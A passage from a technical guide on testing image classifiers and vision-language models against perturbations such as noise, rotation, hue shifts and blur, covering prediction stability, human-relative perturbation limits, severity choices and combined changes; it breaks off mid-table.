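When a perturbation can go in two directions, accuracy may fall faster in one than the other. Rotation is close to symmetrical for ResNet-50, whose accuracy at 10° clockwise is within 0.04 points of its accuracy at 10° anti-clockwise. ResNet-50 loses 16.6 points when images are scaled to 0.5 and 4.8 when they are scaled to 1.5, but halving an image is a bigger change than enlarging it by half. Scales of 0.7 and 1.4 are a fairer pair, because shrinking to 0.7 roughly undoes an enlargement to 1.4. At these scales, ResNet-50 loses 4.0 and 3.5 points, which is nearly even. ViT-L/16 loses 4.2 and 1.5 points, so it handles objects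 that are too large much better than objects that are too small.

The most practical number on a curve is often the delta at which accuracy falls below some floor that the user has chosen. The floor usually lies between two tested deltas, so the tester has to interpolate. If accuracy is A₁ at δ₁, just above the floor F, and A₂ at δ₂, just below it, a straight line between the two points reaches the floor at

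δ* = δ₁ + (δ₂ − δ₁) × (A₁ − F) / (A₁ − A₂)

Take a floor of 60% and ResNet-50 under noise. Its accuracy is 68.2% at level 0.1 and 52.9% at level 0.2, so

δ* = 0.1 + 0.1 × (68.2 − 60) / (68.2 − 52.9) ≈ 0.154

The same calculation gives 0.21 for ResNet-152, 0.23 for ViT-B/16 and 0.29 for ViT-L/16. The four networks' clean accuracies lie within 2.2 points of each other, but the most noise they can tolerate differs by a factor of almost two. For rotation with a floor of 70%, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have nearly equal limits of about 23° and 22°.

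The 0.154 estimate assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line between noise levels 0.1 and 0.2. ResNet-50's noise curve gets steeper over that range, so the true curve probably lies a little above the line and reaches 60% slightly later than 0.154. Running the test at 0.15 and 0.16 would show whether this is right.

### Predictions that change while accuracy holds

In the invented example of five rotated images, the degradation curve was flat even though many predictions changed. In a study of colour using real images, gains partly cancelled losses. Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023), in *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, shifted the hue of ImageNet's validation images in 10° steps around the colour wheel, producing 35 altered sets. They recorded accuracy and prediction consistency for each set.

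For the six sets with shifts of 30° or less in either direction, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet, averaged 66.2%, compared with 69.7% on the originals. That is a modest loss. But 15.3% of its predictions had changed. The published shares are enough to work out where each image went:

| | Right after the shift | Wrong after the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the shift | 63.7% | 6.0% | 69.7% |
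| Wrong before the shift | 2.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Total | 66.2% | 33.8% | 100% |

Accuracy fell by 3.5 points because the network got 6.0% of images newly wrong and only 2.5% newly right. It was wrong both times on another 27.8%, and within that group its answer changed from one wrong class to another for 6.8% of all images. A user who photographs the same object under two lamps and gets two different answers would notice such changes even if accuracy stayed level.

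Predictions that were initially right were much more stable. ResNet-18 kept 91.4% of its right answers in these six sets, but only 69.2% of its wrong ones. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern in every network they checked for it, but do not settle on a cause. One plausible reason is that wrong answers are more often close calls, in which a small change in the scores can put another class on top.

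Averaged over all 35 hue shifts, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 33.1% for AlexNet and from 80.3% to 71.3% for ResNet-50. AlexNet's accuracy declined roughly in a straight line up to a shift of about 80° and then levelled off, and most of the other networks behaved similarly. Changes in saturation, from no colour to double strength, lowered accuracy by an average of 4% of its original value, compared with 22% for hue.

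Comparing every altered image with its original misses another kind of instability, in which a prediction keeps switching as the change grows. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this with *flip probability*. They turned each ImageNet validation image into a short film of more than 30 frames, in which, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame or gradually changes size. They call the collection ImageNet-P. For m films of n frames each, the flip probability is

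FP = (number of neighbouring frames with f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)) / (m(n − 1))

The denominator is the total number of neighbouring pairs of frames. Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean image instead.

ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% on films that change the scale. A film of 31 frames has 30 neighbouring pairs, so the network changes its answer between four and five times per film on average, although neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person. AlexNet changes its answer in 23.5% of pairs when the scale varies and in 4.9% when the brightness varies.

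Networks with the same consistency can have very different flip probabilities. If a network predicts "cat" for the first half of a film and "dog" for the second, its prediction changes only once in 30 pairs, but half of its predictions differ from the original one. If it alternates between "cat" and "dog", half still differ from the original, but the flip probability is 100%. A tester with saved predictions can compute flip probability from an ordinary sweep by ordering the sets by delta and comparing neighbours. The result depends on the step size, so it means little unless the tester reports that too.

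### Why small changes cause errors

Convolutional networks are sensitive to position, which is surprising because they apply the same filter everywhere. If the picture moves by one pixel, the filter's responses should simply move with it. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the problem to downsampling, which keeps only some of the responses, such as every second one, to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre, and the network keeps only the even-numbered columns. The next layer receives the response to an eye in column 40, but if the dog moves one pixel to the right, the response moves to column 41 and is discarded.

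Networks downsample several times. In InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, the total downsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so in theory only one shift in 3,600 is guaranteed to leave the result unchanged. Azulay and Weiss moved or resized 1,000 validation images by a single pixel, and in the worst cases the networks changed their answer almost 30% of the time. To find where the instability arises, they trained separate classifiers on the output of individual layers. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of answers, and the share grew with depth. They also trained a small network with no downsampling on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 images. It gave the same answer wherever the picture was, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of a version with downsampling. This is strong evidence that downsampling causes the instability, but networks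 without it need too much computation to run on large images.

A remedy that needs less computation is to blur the responses before discarding any, so that each remaining value carries some information about its neighbours. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* added this blur to several kinds of network and made their predictions more consistent. But when Azulay and Weiss shrank photographs and placed them on a black background, networks with the blur still changed about 15% of their answers after a one-pixel shift.

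Blurring alone does not stop a shift from changing a network's output, as a small calculation shows. A single response, once blurred, becomes the row 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value leaves 4, 4 or 1, 6, 1, depending on where the row starts. Both add up to 8, so the shift has not yet changed the total. But networks also contain steps that cut off weak responses. If the next step discards everything below 5, the first case leaves nothing and the second leaves 6.

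Downsampling cannot explain sensitivity to hue, and it does not fully explain sensitivity to position, because a network could learn from its training images to ignore small shifts. Training software normally crops each photograph at a random position, so the network sees shifted copies. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns to ignore shifts only for pictures that resemble its training images, and that these are alike in many ways. For example, almost all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the dog's face. To test this, they pasted photographs at different sizes onto a larger background. Near the usual size of 220 pixels, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of answers, but at 100 pixels it altered about 30% for the more modern networks. They also measured how closely each validation image resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set. The chance of a changed answer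 ranged from close to zero for the images that resembled them most to nearly 30% for those that resembled them least.

Maheshwari's figures fit this account. Mirroring the images from left to right lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.2 points, while turning them upside down lowers it by 24.6. Mirroring is a standard part of training, and few published photographs are upside down.

Training on more varied images makes a classifier more stable, mainly under the kinds of variation included in training. AlexNet was originally trained with random colour changes, but later versions such as PyTorch's left them out. When Mertens and colleagues continued training three networks with random shifts of hue and saturation, stability under hue shifts improved by 19% for AlexNet, 13% for VGG16 and 12% for ResNet-18, with no loss of clean accuracy. The architectures had not changed, so this result counts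 against the team's conclusion that colour sensitivity is a property of the architecture. They had based that conclusion on finding similar sensitivity in networks trained on other datasets. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss found that extra shifting and resizing during training made a network more stable mainly under those kinds of change.

Another explanation is that many convolutional networks seem to rely more on texture, such as the pattern of fur, than on an object's outline. Noise and blur destroy fine texture long before they hide an outline, so a network that depends on texture would fail on images that a person finds easy. The usual evidence for this comes from pictures that combine two objects, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly label this picture "cat", while standard convolutional networks tend to label it "elephant".

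Interventions on texture give more direct evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies repainted in other styles, which scrambles texture but keeps shapes. Its mean corruption error, a summary score on ImageNet-C for which lower is better, was 69.3%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so mostly picks up edges. The resulting network tended to classify by shape and resisted fine-grained noise. The ordinary ResNet-34 was more accurate on clean images (73.9% against 69.7%), but the edge-trained one was more accurate in greyscale (64.6% against 62.4%). Strong pixelation, which breaks up edges, hurt the edge-trained network more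 than the ordinary one.

The case for texture is still weaker than the case for downsampling. A network that prefers texture when texture and shape conflict may still be able to use shape when texture is missing. Kihara and colleagues accept this objection, and claim only to have shifted the network's preference. Training on repainted images also does not help with every change. In the hue study, a ResNet-50 trained only on such images changed 17.4% of its answers after shifts of up to 30°, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The network trained on repainted images was also much less accurate on unaltered photographs (60.2% against 80.3%), which probably explains some of the difference, because wrong answers are less stable than right ones.

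### Do newer models still have these weaknesses?

Most of the networks above are old by the field's standards. ResNets date from 2015, and developers now often start from much larger models trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set to test whether such models still react to a one-pixel shift. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving the crop window within a larger image.

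| Model | Same class after a random one-pixel shift | Same class under the worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% |

ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and DINOv2, a large transformer, change their answers less than half as often as ResNet-50. OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, does no better than ResNet-50, so more data alone has not solved the problem. Some of the instability also doesn't show up in the class label. Many developers use the list of numbers these models compute to represent an image, for instance to search for similar pictures. When Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2 to find the most similar image among 1,300 of the same class, a random one-pixel shift changed the result about 15% of the time.

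Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, make the same kinds of error under stronger changes. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of these models 849 multiple-choice questions. They applied 19 corruptions at five levels of severity to each image, without changing the question or the options. Averaged across models, corruptions and severity levels, 39.9% of answers were right both before and after corruption, 12.0% went from right to wrong, 4.8% went from wrong to right, and 43.2% were wrong both times. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 52.0% to 44.7%, but 16.9% of answers changed between right and wrong.

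These rates are higher than ordinary questions would give, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small models changed their answers under corruption. The 13 models are open ones from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The comparison between models is still useful. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean images, 66.7%, and lost the most, 11.5 points, while Falcon2-VLM started at 44.1% and lost only 4.0.

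When corruption changed wrong answers to right ones, this did not show that the models recognised the images better. With four options, a model that switches at random from a wrong answer to another will be right a third of the time. Sui and colleagues also scored how well each model's confidence matched its correctness. As corruption grew more severe, this score improved for questions the models had originally got wrong and worsened by more for those they had got right. They interpret the improvement as instability rather than correction. Other researchers have reported slight accuracy gains for vision-language models on mildly degraded images. If a sweep shows such a gain at a small delta, the tester should count the new errors as well as the new correct answers before calling the model robust.

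A full sweep also lets the tester follow a single image from one level to the next. Sui and colleagues separate images that a model starts getting wrong but later gets right again from those it keeps getting wrong up to the highest level. Two models can have the same degradation curve even if one permanently fails on a few images and the other switches between right and wrong answers on many. When failures are permanent, the tester can look for what the failed images have in common, such as small text that blur makes unreadable. When a model's answers keep switching, its errors at one level poorly predict which images will fail at the next.

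## How large should the changes be?

The largest change in a sweep should leave the original label correct and the object recognisable, and it should be one that could occur in real use. Testers can set this limit from measurements of real conditions, the camera's specifications, or experiments on what people can still recognise. A sweep also needs small and medium changes, because a mild change sometimes lowers accuracy more than a severe one.

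Suppose a tester rotates handwritten digits. The tester learns nothing from rotating a 6 by 2°, since almost any classifier will still read it correctly. Rotating it by 180° makes it a 9, but the label is still 6, so the test marks a classifier wrong for correctly answering "9".

The label-preserving range ends when people can no longer recognise the object or when the label becomes wrong. An upside-down 6 is easy to read, but it looks like a 9, so its label is wrong. In a photograph brightened to pure white, nobody can see the object. The range can also differ between classes. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label when rotated by 180°. ImageNet has separate classes for oranges and lemons, so a hue shift that is harmless for a photograph of a car could give an orange the colour of a lemon. A tester who wants one range for all classes has to use the narrowest, or leave out the affected classes at larger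 deltas and report the omission.

Even when every label stays correct, the maximum size of the changes can determine which of two models has the higher mean accuracy. In Maheshwari's noise sweep, ResNet-152 scores slightly higher than ViT-B/16 on average over levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2 (70.7% against 70.5%). When levels 0.3 and 0.4 are included, ViT-B/16 has the higher mean (61.4% against 58.5%).

### Three ways to set the range

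Measurements from the place of use give the most relevant range and show how often each condition occurs. A factory could photograph a grey card under its inspection camera every hour for a month, then test the classifier across the brightness range that covers 99% of the readings, plus a margin. The right range differs from place to place. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, note that heavy snow may matter less for self-driving cars in the tropics than elsewhere. A month of readings can still miss rare conditions, and a new product has no readings.

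An engineer can calculate limits in advance from the camera settings. If an object crosses the picture at 500 pixels per second and the shutter stays open for a fiftieth of a second, motion blurs the object over 10 pixels. But these calculations leave out causes outside the camera, such as fog.

Human performance instead indicates how much change a classifier should withstand if it is to replace a person's eyes. It is also the only one of the three methods that checks whether the label is still recoverable. It is usually best to take the range from the conditions of use and then check it against what people can recognise. If real conditions include changes that make images unrecognisable to people, as they might for a camera on an unlit road, results from those extremes are still useful, and they measure the camera's limits as much as the classifier's.

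### Measuring change as a person sees it

A human limit expressed as a delta would not mean much, because the same delta can affect two images very differently. Brightening can make objects easier to see in a dark photograph but makes them harder to see in a pale one. The average difference between pixels is no better a measure, because clipping can erase the texture of a polar bear's fur while changing the pixel values very little.

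Hu and colleagues therefore use a measure called *visual change*. It is based on visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the information that a person could extract from the original image is still available in the altered one:

visual change = max(0, 1 − VIF)

A value of 0 means no loss of quality and 1 means that all visual information has gone. To compute VIF, software splits both images into components of fine and coarse detail. It treats an alteration as a weakening of the detail plus added noise, and treats the limits of human vision as a little more noise. In simplified form, the information in one component is

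before the change: ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²)

after the change: ½ log₂(1 + g²s²/(d² + n²))

Here s² is the variance of the detail, g is the factor by which the change weakens it, d² is the variance of the noise the change adds, and n² is the variance of the noise that represents the limits of vision. VIF is the sum of the second quantity over the whole image, divided by the sum of the first.

The formula shows why equal parameters have unequal effects. Take two patches with invented values, n² = 1 and g = 1, and add the same noise, d² = 16, to both:

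| Patch | s² | Information before | Information after | VIF | Visual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong texture | 255 | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Faint texture | 15 | 2 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.23 | 0.77 |

If a change strengthens detail without adding noise, g and VIF are both above 1. The max in the definition then sets visual change to 0, because an improvement should not count as damage. Hu and colleagues also set it to 0 when a separate visibility measure indicates that people could not see the change.

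VIF compares the original and altered images position by position, so it suits noise, blur and changes of colour or contrast, but not rotation, translation or scaling, which move the detail. A photograph tilted by 5° looks almost the same to a person, but nearly all of its detail has moved.

### How much change can people tolerate?

To find human limits on this scale, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online and asked them whether pictures contained a car. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise to stop the viewer from processing it further. The team made 1,000 altered images for each of eight kinds of change and collected five answers per image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The team also collected answers for the originals, since people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures shown this briefly.

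For each kind of change, the team sorted the images by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. This gave two limits, which became two requirements for a classifier:

- *Correctness preservation.* Over all changes up to the first limit, the classifier's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- *Prediction preservation.* Over all changes up to the second limit, the classifier must keep its original prediction at least as often as it does under the very smallest changes. This requirement needs no labels.

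For frost, people stayed as accurate as before up to a visual change of 0.84, and their predictions stayed as consistent as before up to 0.91. Hurried viewers are somewhat inconsistent even when the change is tiny, and the team measured each limit against its own baseline with its own statistical test. Consistency can therefore hold up to a larger change than accuracy, even though accuracy cannot fall unless some predictions change.

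The table gives the limits for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. The team tested only four kinds of change on CIFAR-10.

| Change | ImageNet: correct | ImageNet: same prediction | CIFAR-10: correct | CIFAR-10: same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Shift of red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
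| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |

For brightness, the text of the paper gives slightly different limits from its table, 0.80 and 0.86.

A tester needs a separate limit for each kind of change. The limits in a column would all be the same if visual change measured difficulty perfectly, but those in the first column range from 0.48 to 0.98. Limits from one image collection also don't apply to another. People tolerated much less frost on CIFAR-10's small, blurry pictures than on ImageNet's. Hu and colleagues argue that a limit does apply to new images from the same source, because two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave nearly the same curves as the full set. This is weak evidence, since the full set contains both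 subsets.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, but this does not prove that they are worse than people. ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell from 99.53% on the originals to 99.08% on images with Gaussian noise within the human limit, an estimated loss of 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61. To pass, a model had to have an estimated loss at least 1.645 standard errors below zero, which means doing clearly better on altered images than on the originals. A model that was equally good on both would fail 95% of the time. The rule makes sense for a safety case, where the burden of proof is on the developer.

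### How much of the visible range do five levels cover?

The same experiment showed that ImageNet-C's five levels don't match what people tolerate. The brightness levels go beyond the human limit, while those for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of it. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, went further and tested models over the whole scale, from no visual change to complete loss. Their procedure for each corruption is:

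1. Draw an image and a random parameter value from everything the corruption allows, alter the image, and record its visual change. Repeat this 50,000 times.
2. Sort the altered images into 40 groups by visual change and compute the model's accuracy in each group.
3. Fit a smooth curve that starts at the model's clean accuracy and never rises.
4. Take the area beneath the curve from 0 to 1.

If a model is 80% accurate up to a visual change of 0.5, and its accuracy then falls in a straight line to zero at 1, the area under the accuracy curve is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Calculating the same area with prediction consistency instead of accuracy gives a second score.

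The procedure records the random amount applied to each image and sorts the images into groups afterwards, so the results for different amounts are not combined into one average. Images in a group share the same level of visual change, though their parameter values may differ. By convention, the area gives equal weight to every part of the scale. Shen and colleagues suggest other weights where they suit the application, such as more weight on heavy snow for use in the Arctic.

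To compare this with ImageNet-C, they divided the scale into narrow bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
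| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

Five parameter values cover more than five bins because the same value changes some images more than others. Even so, ImageNet-C misses between two fifths and two thirds of the scale. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, so it cannot show how a model performs under faint noise. The new test sets also have gaps at the low end for shot noise and impulse noise. The strength of these corruptions rises exponentially with the parameter, so evenly spread parameter values produce few mild images, and performance in the gaps has to be estimated from the fitted curve.

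Filling in the missing part of the scale changed some comparisons. Two versions of NoisyMix, a ResNet-50 trained to resist noise, were almost equally accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one had a larger area. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images was more accurate than one also trained on ordinary photographs, but it had a smaller area. A likely reason is its low accuracy on clean and nearly clean pictures, which ImageNet-C's noise levels leave out. Accuracy and consistency also ranked some models differently. DeiT-B, a vision transformer, had a larger area for accuracy than a ConvNeXt trained against adversarial attacks, but a smaller one for consistency.

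### Comparing models with people

Shen and colleagues also drew the same curves for people. They showed 7,718 online participants pictures with 14 types of corruption, again for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. The participants gave about 70,000 answers on altered images. Their accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point that depended on the corruption.

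Two measures compare a model's curve with the human one. The *Human-Relative Model Robustness Index* (HMRI) is

HMRI = 1 − (area between the curves where people are ahead) / (area under the human curve)

It equals 1 if the model is at least as good as people everywhere on the scale. The *Model Robustness Superiority Index* (MRSI) is

MRSI = (area between the curves where the model is ahead) / (area under the model's curve)

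MRSI is 0 if the model is never ahead of humans. For a standard ResNet-50 on images with median blur, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.532, HMRI was 0.635 and MRSI was 0. Because the model was never ahead, HMRI is the model's area divided by the human area, so the human area is 0.532 / 0.635 ≈ 0.84.

Reporting the two measures separately keeps a lead at some levels of visual change from hiding a deficit at others. With uniform noise, DeiT-B came closer to human performance overall than the smaller DeiT-S, but its accuracy fell sharply beyond a visual change of about 0.8. DeiT-S stayed more accurate in that range, which gave it the higher MRSI.

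None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole range of Gaussian noise, and the gap was widest for blur. Three models matched people's consistency, and once visual change exceeded 0.85 they were also more accurate than people. Heavily altered images can therefore still contain information that a person misses at a glance. The point where people start to fail is a reasonable place to end a test, but recognition may still be possible beyond it.

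The true label-preserving range may be wider than the limits from these experiments, because people given more than 200 milliseconds to look would probably recognise more. But it may be narrower for ImageNet labels such as terrier breeds, because choosing among 1,000 classes is much harder than the experiments' tasks of spotting a car or choosing among 16 categories. Someone may see that a noisy picture contains a dog without being able to tell which terrier it is.

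*SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the damage often obscures the object, so the human limits for noise may seem generous by comparison. That decision came from looking at examples, not from a human experiment, but it is a sensible precaution where the labels are fine-grained.

Testers can use the published limits without repeating the experiments. They can compute visual change for every image at each delta and stop the sweep when, say, more than 5% of images exceed the human limit for that perturbation. It is also worth asking a few colleagues to label a hundred images at the largest delta, because the published limits come from particular tasks and image collections. Visual change does not work for geometric changes, so this labelling test is the main option for them.

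### Does a stronger change always do more harm?

Testing only the strongest level of a change saves time but can miss the worst case, because accuracy does not always fall as the change grows stronger. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) show this in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested open vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about images, using 42 kinds of change at low, medium and high severity, and seven others, such as flips, that are either on or off. Their main comparison covers nine models on MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the image, and MMMU-Pro, whose questions depend more on reasoning.

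On MMBench, the lowest level of glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness, the highest level of that change, lowered it by only 1.6 points. A change that looks drastic can therefore have little effect on accuracy. Each perturbation has its own scale, so "low" and "high" are not comparable across perturbations.

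Reversals within a single perturbation are more surprising. The table shows the average number of points that three model families lose on MMBench under glass blur.

| Models | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

A tester who ran only the highest level would underestimate the harm in all three. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels and also blurs the picture, but the published settings vary only the blur. A possible explanation is that stronger blur smooths away some of the jagged edges left by the shuffling. If so, the three levels aren't increasing amounts of the same distortion.

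Saxena and colleagues counted how often such reversals happen. They recorded a violation whenever a model lost more accuracy at low severity than at medium, or more at medium than at high. They also computed the Spearman correlation between severity and accuracy loss, which is 1 if the loss rises at every step and around 0 if there is no pattern.

| Questions | Curves with a violation | Mean Spearman correlation |
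|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% | 0.34 |

Many of these violations are probably due to chance. The tests used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and a difference of one question was enough to count as a violation. If the three losses came in random order, 83% of curves would have a violation, because only one of the six possible orders rises throughout. The MMMU-Pro figure is closer to 83% than to zero. This is not surprising, because images there raised accuracy by only 11.9 points over having no image, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, and damaging an image more severely has little effect when a model barely uses it. Glass blur is stronger evidence of a real violation, since the same reversal appeared in three families.

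The flips in this benchmark show why labels need checking even when a change looks harmless. Turning images upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 other changes caused at their highest level. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models rely on objects being the right way up. That is plausible, but if a question asks which object is on top, flipping the image also changes the correct answer.

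Testing only the strongest level may therefore miss the worst case, and it doesn't measure accuracy under the milder conditions that a classifier will meet most often. If there is time for only three altered sets, a small, a medium and a large change are more informative than three extreme ones. Because accuracy can rise again at stronger levels, it is also better to plot the raw accuracies before fitting a curve. A curve that can never rise, like the one Shen and colleagues use, would flatten a real dip.

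### Where to put the deltas

**Steps should be smaller near the normal condition.** For rotation, a tester might use 1°, 2°, 5°, 10°, 20° and 30° instead of six equal steps of 5°, since small tilts are usually the most common.

It is best to run a coarse sweep first, then add a level between any two neighbours whose accuracies differ by more than a chosen amount. In Maheshwari's sweep, ResNet-50 loses 54.2 points of accuracy between no noise and level 0.4, so keeping every gap to 5 points or less takes at least 11 steps, or 12 sets including the unaltered one.

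**The best step sizes depend on the perturbation.** For noise, doubling the amount each time (0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and so on) gives a larger share of mildly noisy images than equal steps do. For contrast and scale, where the delta is a factor, multiplying and dividing by the same number gives balanced pairs, such as 0.5 and 2.

Properties such as brightness should be varied in both directions, because a classifier that copes with bright images may fail on dark ones. *VLM-RobustBench* has separate settings for raising and lowering brightness, contrast, saturation and gamma (a correction that mainly affects mid-tones). The limits can differ between the two directions. For example, the paper's darkest setting divides brightness by ten, while its brightest multiplies it by 2.5.

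The tester should state the upper limit and the reason for it, such as "rotation up to 15° either way, because the mount cannot tilt further", so that readers can judge whether the range is fair. The limit should be fixed before the tester sees any results, because moving it can change which classifier wins, as the noise sweep above shows. Testing one or two larger changes can still help show how the classifier eventually fails, as long as those results are left out of any average or pass mark.

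## What do tests of one change at a time miss?

Tests of one change at a time miss failures that occur only when two or more changes coincide. Night photographs are often blurred as well as dark because the shutter stays open longer, and a classifier may lose more accuracy on them than separate tests of darkness and blur would suggest. Testing every combination soon requires thousands of image sets, but a tester can cover every pair of settings with far fewer.

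### When two drops do not add up

Two changes *interact* if their joint effect on accuracy differs from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = (drop from both changes) − (drop from the first alone + drop from the second alone)

If the result is zero, the drops are additive. A positive result means that the combination does more harm than the separate tests suggest. Here is an invented example:

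| Images | Accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90% | |
| Darkened | 80% | 10 |
| Blurred | 75% | 15 |
| Both, if the drops were additive | 65% | 25 |
| Both, as measured | 50% | 40 |

The interaction is 15 points, and no sweep of darkness or blur alone could reveal it.

Large drops in accuracy cannot simply be added together, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Arif and colleagues therefore multiply the accuracies. If a classifier is 90% accurate under one change and 80% under another, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under both, provided that the changes act independently. This works when accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100%. Otherwise the product counts the errors on those images twice and should be divided by the accuracy on them. In the invented example, this gives 0.80 × 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 67%, so the 50% accuracy under both changes is lower than predicted by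 either adding the drops or multiplying the accuracies.

Real interactions can be this large. Engstrom and colleagues tested random rotations of up to 30°, random shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, and both together. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy standard networks lost on three image collections. MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

| | Shift | Rotation | Sum | Both together |
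|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1 | 17.3 | 21.3 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet | 2.7 | 8.1 | 10.8 | 12.6 |

On CIFAR-10, applying the changes together lowers accuracy by ten points more than the sum of the drops from each change alone. These figures are averages over random amounts of change, so the gap could be larger or smaller at specific fixed amounts.

Other combinations of changes do less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets that differed in one or more ways, such as a colour missing from the training images. Several differences at once were usually harder than one, but when one was particularly hard, the easier ones tended to add little. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) describes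 a similar pattern in a small pilot with one vision-language model. Most combinations of three changes did about as much harm as the sum of their separate effects, or less, possibly because the changes removed the same information.

Networks can fail on combined changes even when those changes destroy no information. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained networks on images with one of six changes at a time, including blur, noise, inverted colours and a 90° rotation, then tested them on 160 combinations. With a single change, accuracy was close to that of a network trained and tested on unaltered images, so a test of single changes would have found almost nothing wrong. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, and with five or six it rarely exceeded chance. Ordinary networks fell short of the unaltered level on every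 pair, including pairs that destroy no information, such as inverted colours and a 90° rotation.

### The order of two changes

Software applies changes one after another, and the order can matter. A blur that averages four pixels at a time halves any noise already in the image, as shrinking does, but it doesn't affect noise added afterwards.

Blurring first is closer to what happens in a camera, where movement blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. A sensible default is to apply changes in the order they would affect a real image, starting with changes in the scene, such as fog, followed by blur, sensor noise and file compression. Testing every order as well would take much more computation. Arif and colleagues calculate that three perturbations with six levels each, including no change, give 216 combinations if order is ignored and 916 if it counts.

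### A study with 69 image sets

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) tested pairs of changes, applying each pair in both orders. They made 69 sets of CIFAR-10 images, one unaltered and 68 with one or two changes. The changes were salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), Gaussian noise, and rotation by 30° or 60° in either direction. They paired salt-and-pepper noise with Gaussian noise and with rotation.

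They also trained classifiers on altered images. They took pretrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and trained each network separately on nine sets of 500 images: one unaltered, four with a single change and four with two changes. They then ran the resulting 27 classifiers on all 69 test sets. The table gives averages over the three networks.

| Training images | Mean accuracy over the 69 sets | Accuracy on the worst set | Coefficient of variation |
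|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.3% | 85.0% | 2.9% |
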